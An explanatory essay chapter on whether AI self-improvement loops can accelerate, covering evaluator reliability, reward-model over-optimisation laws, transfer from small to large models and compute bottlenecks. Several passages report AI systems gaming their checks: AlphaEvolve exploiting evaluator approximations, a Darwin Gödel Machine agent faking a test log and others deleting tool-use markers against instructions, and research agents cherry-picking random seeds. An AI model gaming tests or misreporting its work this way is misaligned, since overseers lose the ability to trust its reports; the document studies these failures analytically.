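A second evaluator would help even if it were no more accurate than the first, as long as it made different mistakes. Suppose it also passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that the 10% rate holds even for the wrong answers the first never catches. Using it once after the third round would raise accuracy from 78% to 97%. Song and colleagues found a modest benefit of this kind in practice. With their largest Qwen-2 model, the best single scoring method gave a gap of 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three methods gave a gap of 3.7.

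Real training doesn't copy answers in fixed proportions. A model that learns one undetectable trick may apply it to many other problems, so the trick could spread faster than in this example. With learned reward models, which the next section discusses, true quality can also rise and then fall. How far a loop can improve a system therefore depends less on how often the evaluator is wrong than on whether the system can repeatedly find the same mistake.

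### Proof checkers and AlphaEvolve

Formal proof checkers come closest to having no repeatable mistakes. Lean, the one most widely used in recent AI work, checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. An AI system can make a million failed attempts without making a false proof any more likely to pass. The AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, described earlier, came with a Lean version. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can gain on random inputs. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified this proof too, and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. The AI system was clearly not limited to imitating earlier human proofs here, and people can accept the result without trusting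 the system.

Google's AlphaEvolve uses evaluators from the next level down. A person supplies a starting program and code that runs and scores each candidate. Language models write variations on high-scoring programs, the evaluator scores them, and the best become the starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a way of assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also sped up an important step in training the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%.

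Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, the second result helps build AlphaEvolve's successors. But halving the training time would take 69 such improvements, so a reliable evaluator doesn't guarantee fast self-improvement. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. The system had also found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory in two days, a task that had taken people months.

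These tasks suit automatic evaluation because programs are easy to time and Google could limit the harm from a bad candidate. The job-assignment rule, for instance, only ranks machines that another part of the system has already found suitable. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

AlphaEvolve had more chances to exploit its evaluators in mathematics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution on most of them and improved on several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited approximations in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, if a solution must be a function that is never negative, the evaluator can check only finitely many points, so it will pass a function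 that dips below zero between them.

On one problem, the researchers replaced a limited check with a complete one. AlphaEvolve searched a finite version of ordinary space for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. It found a promising pattern in three dimensions, a second AI system wrote a proof that the pattern always works, and a third turned that proof into one that Lean could check. In four dimensions, the proof needed mathematics that was too advanced for the third system, so the researchers had to check it by hand. AI systems have since written Lean proofs of far more ambitious results.

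Evaluators also take work to write. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but they mostly chose problems that involved maximizing or minimizing a number. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. In some fields, even months of work may not produce a good evaluator. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that clinical medicine, complex biology and social science often have no cheap and reliable evaluator. Google DeepMind likewise describes AlphaEvolve as a tool for problems whose solutions a computer can verify.

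### Anthropic's training-speed test

Much of AI research does have such evaluators. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

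The task and the measure stayed the same, so the rise from 3 to 52 reflects better models, not an easier test. Measured speed is also hard to fake, although a program could still run faster by skipping work that the correctness checks don't cover. The result is strong evidence that AI can far surpass people at a research task with a clear target, but much weaker evidence about tasks where the target is in doubt.

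For open-ended programming tasks, Anthropic has to use a weaker evaluator: another copy of Claude, which decides whether each session succeeded. It reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. The increase is too large to dismiss, and Anthropic's staff also had to correct Claude less often. But if newer models had become better at appearing to succeed, some of the increase could reflect that instead of real progress.

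### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests changes to its own code, has a good but incomplete evaluator. It starts with a simple coding agent made of a fixed language model and software that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads records of its benchmark attempts, proposes a change to its own code and makes it. The system then tests the new version on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

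In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran 80 iterations of self-editing using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests fixes to real bugs in open-source software with the projects' own tests. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% over about two weeks. The score of another self-editing agent, SICA, rose from 17% to 53% on 50 problems of the same kind, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

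Taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates progress. If 80 agents each had a 40% chance of solving each of 60 problems, the luckiest would score about 55%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reduced this risk by testing the most promising agents on 200 problems. The best agent also did well on tests that had played no part in its selection, so most of its gain was real. On a different coding benchmark, it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. With a newer language model, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%.

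The method assumes that an agent that scores higher on the benchmark will also be better at improving agents. An experiment gave this some support, because progress slowed much sooner when the original agent made all the changes than when its improved descendants did. But the language model never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how far such a loop could go if it could also train better models.

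The system also learned to get around checks. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The log stayed in the text the agent was working from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. The benchmark ran its own tests on the finished code, so a fake log alone couldn't raise the score.

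In a separate experiment, the developers tried to make the system fix this habit. They marked real uses of tools and rewarded agents for not inventing any. Many agents found proper solutions, but some removed the markers even though the developers had told them not to, and one of these got a perfect score. People noticed because the archive records every change. An agent that can alter its own evaluator can reach the highest score without improving, so a self-improving system needs at least one check that it can't edit.

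### When a benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified has become a poor evaluator. Anthropic notes that models went from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it in two years, and a benchmark that every candidate passes can't show which is best. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

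Faulty tests matter most for strong systems. Suppose that for 5% of the problems, the tests reject correct solutions unless they match a detail the problem never mentioned. An agent that works only from the problem descriptions can then score at most 95%. One that scores 97% has probably seen the expected solutions, and a loop that selects the highest score will favor memorization over skill. When agents score between 20% and 50%, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments, there is much more real skill left to measure, so the same faults do less damage. An unchanged evaluator can therefore be good enough for several generations of agents and then give misleading results for the next.

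A benchmark that has become too easy limits the field as a whole only temporarily, because people can write a harder one. That takes time, and they must be able to tell whether a solution to the harder problem is right. Chen and colleagues describe systems that generate new tasks as the old ones become too easy. Such systems could speed up the work, but someone or something still has to check that the new tasks measure the right ability.

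### Evaluators that improve too

The best reply to the argument from evaluators is that evaluators can improve too. Song and colleagues paired models with one another and found that better models make better judges. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can catch some errors that people don't, but it would still have missed the other two-thirds.

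Some researchers now improve the evaluator and the system together. Chen and colleagues count at least five versions of this idea from 2026 alone, including programs that develop alongside the tests used to evaluate them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe another, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which evaluators and agents develop together in limited stages so that the target doesn't shift constantly. But an evaluator and a system that learn from each other can come to share the same mistakes. In the numerical example, the second evaluator helped only because it could catch what the first always missed. If it had been trained on the first evaluator's decisions, it would have learned to pass the same 2%.

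A-Evolve-Training, described earlier, escaped this because it could compare its internal score with an external one. Science corrects itself in a similar way. Peer reviewers approve plenty of bad papers, but other researchers later try to use the results, and those that don't work tend to lose support. Scientists have made enormous progress without a perfect evaluator. A self-improving system doesn't need one either, but it does need checks whose errors differ from its own.

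### What a proof leaves open

Another way to get better evaluators is to move more work to the top of the hierarchy. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. Until recently, this took too much labor for most software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof.

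A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided that they do one thing at a time and their input is below a set size. It doesn't show that the programs give the right answer. If an AI system also writes the statement to prove, someone has to judge whether it is the right statement, and that judgement comes from lower in the hierarchy.

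Formal verification is more useful for some parts of AI research than for others. It could show that faster training code always computes the same result as the old code, so a self-improvement loop could safely accept thousands of such changes. But it can't show that a new mixture of training data will produce a model that is better at research. People or AI systems have to find that out by experiment, usually on a small model, and trust that the result will carry over to a large one.

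## The view that gains fail to carry over to new tasks and larger scales

An experiment on one model helps a company build the next only if the result carries over, and a self-improvement loop itself makes that less certain. Developers check their evaluators, tests and training methods on existing models, then use them to build a model that behaves differently. The new model can bring three distribution shifts. If it is better, it will produce kinds of work the evaluator has never judged. People will give it tasks the tests didn't cover, and it may be far larger than any model the training method was tried on.

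Some researchers conclude that gains shrink from one turn of the loop to the next, so a loop can look productive in its own experiments and still slow down. The usual reply is that developers can collect new data, retrain the evaluator and test at several scales. These remedies often help but take time and compute, so distribution shift seems more likely to slow a loop than to stop it.

### Pushing an evaluator out of its range

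Developers train a reward model to score answers, using pairs labelled with the answer people preferred. They then train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that this second stage changes which answers the language model gives, and that the new ones may have been rare or absent among the original pairs. A reward model that was accurate on the old answers may therefore be wrong about the new ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A language model trained with it can raise its score by apologising more.

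*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how such errors grow with training. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled the training data for other reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised answers against these imperfect copies and treated the original model's score as the "true" one.

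They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain R in true score follows

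best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. At small distances, the answers still resemble the ones the reward model was trained on, so a higher score usually means a better answer. At larger distances, this connection weakens. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the language model will keep lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping, and the reward model will keep raising their scores.

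For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the true score measured in standard deviations, the law gives the following.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing among 60,000 answers would give a worse result than choosing among six. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n law after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and the law then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

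Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked at a larger d. In reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so raising α/β from 4 to 5 lets training go 2.7 times as far before the true score falls. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model sooner. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance. That is mildly reassuring for self-improvement, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warned that the law might break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the evaluator.

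### What newer work has changed

Some training methods learn directly from people's preferences and have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning version of Gao and colleagues' law fits these methods too.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest achievable true score grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this rule, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons takes a trillion. A rule based on log M fitted almost as well in some of the experiments, and under that rule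 doubling the gain would take a million. Under either rule, more data of the same kind soon stops helping much. The theory assumes a fixed starting model and comparisons chosen in advance, but a self-improvement loop can replace the model and choose new comparisons after each round, so the rule doesn't set a ceiling on the whole process.

A better-designed evaluator can also stay accurate for longer. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, adjusted a judge with about 26 billion parameters so that its scores worked as probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be right should be right. They used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, without showing the judge any reference answers. The model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, practically the same as when they trained it with the answer key. The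 judge's average calibration error on the model's own answers was 0.074, about half that of a judge built from the same network without this method. The gap between the judge's scores and the truth didn't widen during training.

On problems that the original model mostly failed, though, the judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 28% of being right, but only 17% were right. The experiment was also an easy case, because the judge was fifteen times larger than the model and the training lasted only 100 steps. A recursive loop eventually requires evaluators that can judge models as capable as themselves, most of all on hard problems.

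### Retraining the evaluator after every round

Developers can keep an evaluator in range by collecting judgements on the latest model's answers and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all of them together gain

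R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. The formula also can't hold forever, because the law fails at very short distances.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. After a single round, prolonged training drove the true score below zero, but with retraining the score stayed positive even at large distances. For most methods, however, the improvements faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried.

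The best design had two drawbacks. First, each new reward model had to learn from all the comparisons collected so far, so the fourth needed four times as much training as the first, and the four together needed ten times as much. Second, the language model had to start each round from its original state. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, it did not recover from earlier over-optimisation. Restarting fits poorly with recursive self-improvement, where each generation is supposed to build on the last, although the loop can still keep the better reward model.

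In these simulations, new judgements arrived almost at once. In research they can take much longer, because testing an AI system's proposal may require a series of experiments. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that uses information from inside the language model to adjust continuously as the language model changes during training. This could reduce the delay between rounds, but it can't show whether a new kind of research idea works, because the language model doesn't yet contain that information.

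### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

The next round of self-improvement may need skills that the last one didn't train. Reinforcement learning works best on problems with checkable answers, but AI research also involves writing, planning and weighing several aims at once. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI agents will do well at improving single measures, such as how accurately a model predicts text, without necessarily making models better at building models. A model that predicts text more accurately isn't always more useful. In Lambert's experience, most of the difficulty late in training comes from gaining the last few per cent of performance without damaging other abilities.

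Some evidence supports this worry. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics didn't carry their gains over to other fields. The training method made a large difference. Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, either by imitating a stronger model's solutions or by reinforcement learning on the final answers. On tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the original model averaged 45.7%, the copy trained by reinforcement learning 53.2%, and the better of two imitators 29.0%. Imitation also changed the model's outputs much more than reinforcement learning did, even on subjects unrelated to mathematics.

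Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can therefore help on other tasks, but perhaps only to a limited extent. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways, using 5,000 prompts each time.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
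| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the chat score a lot, but only to about half of what direct training achieved. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap, because another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields scored 30.3 on chat. A second AI judge gave lower scores but ranked the methods in the same order.

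Chat training also improved mathematics performance almost as much as mathematics training did, even though it never used a reference answer. Most of that improvement came from the first thousand prompts, which suggests that the training was partly bringing out abilities the base model already had. Strong transfer of this kind provides little evidence about skills that a model still has to learn.

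These results leave developers with a trade-off. Exact checkers are hard to fool, but in Yin and colleagues' experiments they didn't reward much of what makes an open-ended answer good. Reward models do reward those qualities, but at the risk of over-optimisation. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by turning an open-ended task into a game with a checkable result. The program secretly makes one participant a "spy", and the others vote on who it is. Because the program assigned the role, it can score every guess exactly. Participants also earn more for their own work if they attract fewer votes, so no person or reward model has to judge the work. But the method helps only if doing well in the game goes along with doing the original task well, so developers still have to choose the right measure.

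None of this directly tests long research projects, which Yin and colleagues leave to future work. Claude's growing success on open-ended programming, described earlier, suggests that progress extends beyond checkable tasks, though it doesn't show which kind of training led to the improvement.

### Anthropic's automated study of weak supervision

Research on small models has to carry over to large ones, and an experiment from April 2026 shows how that can fail. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

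The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, a student that was right 70% of the time would have recovered half the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, working 800 hours in total. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

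The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code. They did better when people gave each one a different starting direction, because otherwise they soon settled on the same few ideas. The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the agents had far more working hours and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some cheated, for instance by trying many random seeds and keeping the best score. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them ignore the teacher. Even so, a rise from 23% to 97% on held-out data is too large to dismiss.

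The results carried over less well as the setting changed. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and code without altering the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was weaker on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. They used a method that had recovered 78% of the gap, rather than the one that had recovered 97%. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method compares the weak teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences to estimate which labels are likely to be wrong, then corrects them. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too faint to correct much. The researchers suspect they measured those preferences badly,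 since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

One failed attempt with one idea is weak evidence that small-scale research doesn't transfer, but it does show that success at a small scale can depend on a feature of the models or data that nobody thought to check. The agents could search so quickly because each training run took less than two hours. Only small models train that fast, and using them made the results less certain to hold at full size. Later in 2026, Anthropic extended the approach to public benchmarks for several alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy.

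### Improvements that grow with scale

Small experiments can also understate how much an idea helps at larger scales. Better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain altogether, and they estimate that the remaining ones gave less than another tenfold, which puts the total gain at small scales below 100-fold.

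Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 77 times at the scale of large training runs in 2017.

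The other change corrected a mistake caused partly by small experiments. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models and comparatively little on more text. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. The earlier advice worked reasonably well at the model sizes it was based on, but it left larger models with too little training data.

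Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The figure depends on a long extrapolation, because their largest models had only 29 million parameters. They also found that gains overlap. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but using all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. If a self-improvement loop tests proposals one at a time, its results could therefore greatly overstate the gain from combining them.

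If this account is right, it weakens some evidence for a software explosion. Estimates of the returns ratio r come from periods when the compute behind leading models grew about fourfold a year. Part of the measured progress would then have come from running existing ideas at larger scales, which a loop with a fixed stock of chips can't keep doing. Eth and Davidson's allowance for fixed hardware, described earlier, may therefore be too small. However, an AI company starting the loop would already have enough chips to benefit from ideas that help only at today's largest scales, as long as it could recognise them.

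### Predicting large models from small ones

Scaling laws offer a way to recognise such ideas. Researchers train models of several sizes with each method, rather than just one, then fit a curve to each method's results to predict which will do better at a larger size. This comparison would have favoured the Transformer even in small experiments, because its advantage was already growing with model size.

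Researchers had considered these curves unreliable below about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the main problem was poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each training step. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size revealed no scaling law. One appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256, even though the smallest models had only 4 million parameters. Larger models were less sensitive, and the share of random combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. An idea can therefore look bad in a small experiment only because nobody found the right settings for it.

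Lourie and colleagues used their method to study where in a Transformer to put the layers that keep its internal signals within a steady range, a question that had taken the field years to settle. Using small models, they correctly found that placing these layers before each main operation works better as models grow.

Testing this thoroughly is practical. If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run at 268 million parameters uses about as much compute as 4,000 runs at 4 million. Trying 256 combinations at each doubling from 4 to 34 million parameters would use about as much as five runs at 268 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, and a company can run all the combinations at once.

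Predictions from small experiments are still least certain where they matter most for self-improvement. Lourie and colleagues tested their curves only on models with up to 268 million parameters, and they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate further. Their method also compares model designs trained on the same data, so it can't reliably predict the effect of a new data mixture. The curves forecast how well a model predicts text, not how well it does a particular job, and in earlier work that the team cites, as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Developers still have to train and test a large model to evaluate changes to data or abilities such as research skill, and they can't start that run until the small experiments have shown what to try.

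## The view that compute and diminishing returns bind first

AI systems that do research and think a hundred times faster than people would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. People who regard compute as the tightest limit expect self-improvement to slow down early if there are plenty of these systems but a fixed stock of chips. Many of them add that discoveries take more compute as research goes on, so the same chips would yield fewer discoveries each year.

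### How labour and experiments combine

The equation for the software loop treats research effort as a single quantity. To include experiments, economists split effort into labour (L), the thinking done by people and AI systems, and experiment compute (K), the computing power that tests their ideas. The simplest way to combine the two is a Cobb–Douglas function:

effort = L^a × K^(1−a)

The exponent a is the weight of labour. If it is 0.55, ten times as much labour gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as much effort. Ten times as much compute gives 2.8 times as much, and ten times as much of both gives ten times as much. Labour alone can increase effort without limit, and a thousandfold increase in labour would speed research up 45-fold, but extra labour always yields less than it would if compute grew too.

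This makes an explosion harder to reach, because only a fraction a of each percentage gain in AI labour turns into effort. The loop speeds up only if a × r is above 1, so with a at 0.55, the returns ratio r has to exceed 1.8. If compute and staff grew at similar rates in the years covered by the earlier estimates of r, the central values of 1.07 and 1.2 are well below that threshold, and 1.89 is just above it.

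The weights are uncertain. A company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to its weight, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If compute therefore has a weight of about two-thirds, the loop keeps only a third of its strength. Ho and Whitfill find in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that this pushes the returns below the threshold. But spending matches the weights only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. There are few top AI researchers to hire, so labour's weight may well be larger than its share of spending.

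A more general formula allows for a hard cap:

effort = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches Cobb–Douglas. Below 0 the inputs are complements, so no amount of one can make up for a fixed supply of the other. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ, and the inputs are complements when σ is below 1.

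With equal weights, ρ = −1 and compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). This describes a project that is half thinking and half waiting for experiments. Ten times as much labour cuts the thinking time to a tenth, so the project takes 55% as long and research goes 1.8 times as fast. Unlimited labour removes the thinking time but leaves the wait, so research only doubles in speed. For any ρ below 0, the maximum speedup is α^(1/ρ).

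| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |

The table assumes equal weights. In the column for ten times the labour, the last three rows are almost the same, although one allows unlimited acceleration and another stops at 32. A company whose research labour had grown only tenfold could hardly tell which of these rows applied to it.

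### Attempts to measure substitution

Epoch AI lacked data on AI research, so it borrowed a figure from American manufacturing, where one study estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to ρ of about −0.4 and a cap of roughly six times the present speed. But a factory is a poor model of an AI company, and the mix of labour and capital varied far less in the manufacturing data than it would in an intelligence explosion.

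Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead used data on AI companies: headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher. σ is the percentage change in compute per researcher for each 1% change in relative prices.

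The result was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute in its largest training runs. They did this because a realistic test of an idea may have to grow as leading models grow. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

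The two answers differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the scale of the latest model became more expensive relative to wages. Companies bought far more compute per employee, and they kept paying for the compute these experiments needed even as the experiments became more expensive.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, which leaves the second method with almost no evidence about its main variable. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill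 and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They call the results "qualitatively similar", but 0.89 implies complements, while the original estimate implied substitutes.

That lower figure doesn't necessarily imply a cap. The adjustment treats better algorithms as reducing the compute a task needs. If they reduce it for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, a software loop multiplies both inputs, so the balance between them stays the same and σ hardly matters. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that don't grow along with the models.

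### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

A few months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, Tom Davidson pointed out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that over the previous decade the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run must therefore have fallen, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which only near-frontier experiments count. It is weaker evidence about a self-improvement loop with fixed hardware, because the total compute used for experiments was rising throughout that decade.

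Davidson also doubts that the caps are realistic. With ρ at −0.4, the formula implies that an unlimited number of the best possible researchers at a company today could make its algorithms improve only about six times as fast. But they could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early, design each one to answer several questions and make every piece of code faster, so he finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The formula also counts workers without allowing for how clever they are, and the manufacturing data include nothing comparable to a workforce that keeps getting smarter. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

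A further problem is that any cap expressed as a multiple of today's speed depends on how scarce labour and compute are today relative to each other. For an AI company with the same chips but a single, slow employee, the formula with ρ at −1 and equal weights would allow an unlimited workforce to go only twice as fast as that one person, which is absurd. The caps in the table hold only if labour and compute are about equally scarce at present, and nobody has shown that they are.

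The evidence in the last section partly supports Davidson, because small experiments revealed a lot about network design but much less about training data or research skill. Compute would then limit some kinds of research long before others, and AI researchers would presumably shift towards the kinds that need little of it. Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, where the cap has little effect until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. Even so, he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at only 10% to 40%.

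### Diminishing returns

A loop could have all the experiments it wants and still slow down if better AI is only slightly better at improving AI. Suppose that the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of capability, I:

dI/dt = k × log I

If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of capability, it only doubles when capability rises from a thousand to a million. Capability then grows roughly as t × log t, which is only slightly faster than a straight line. There is no intelligence explosion, even though each AI builds a better successor, as Good imagined.

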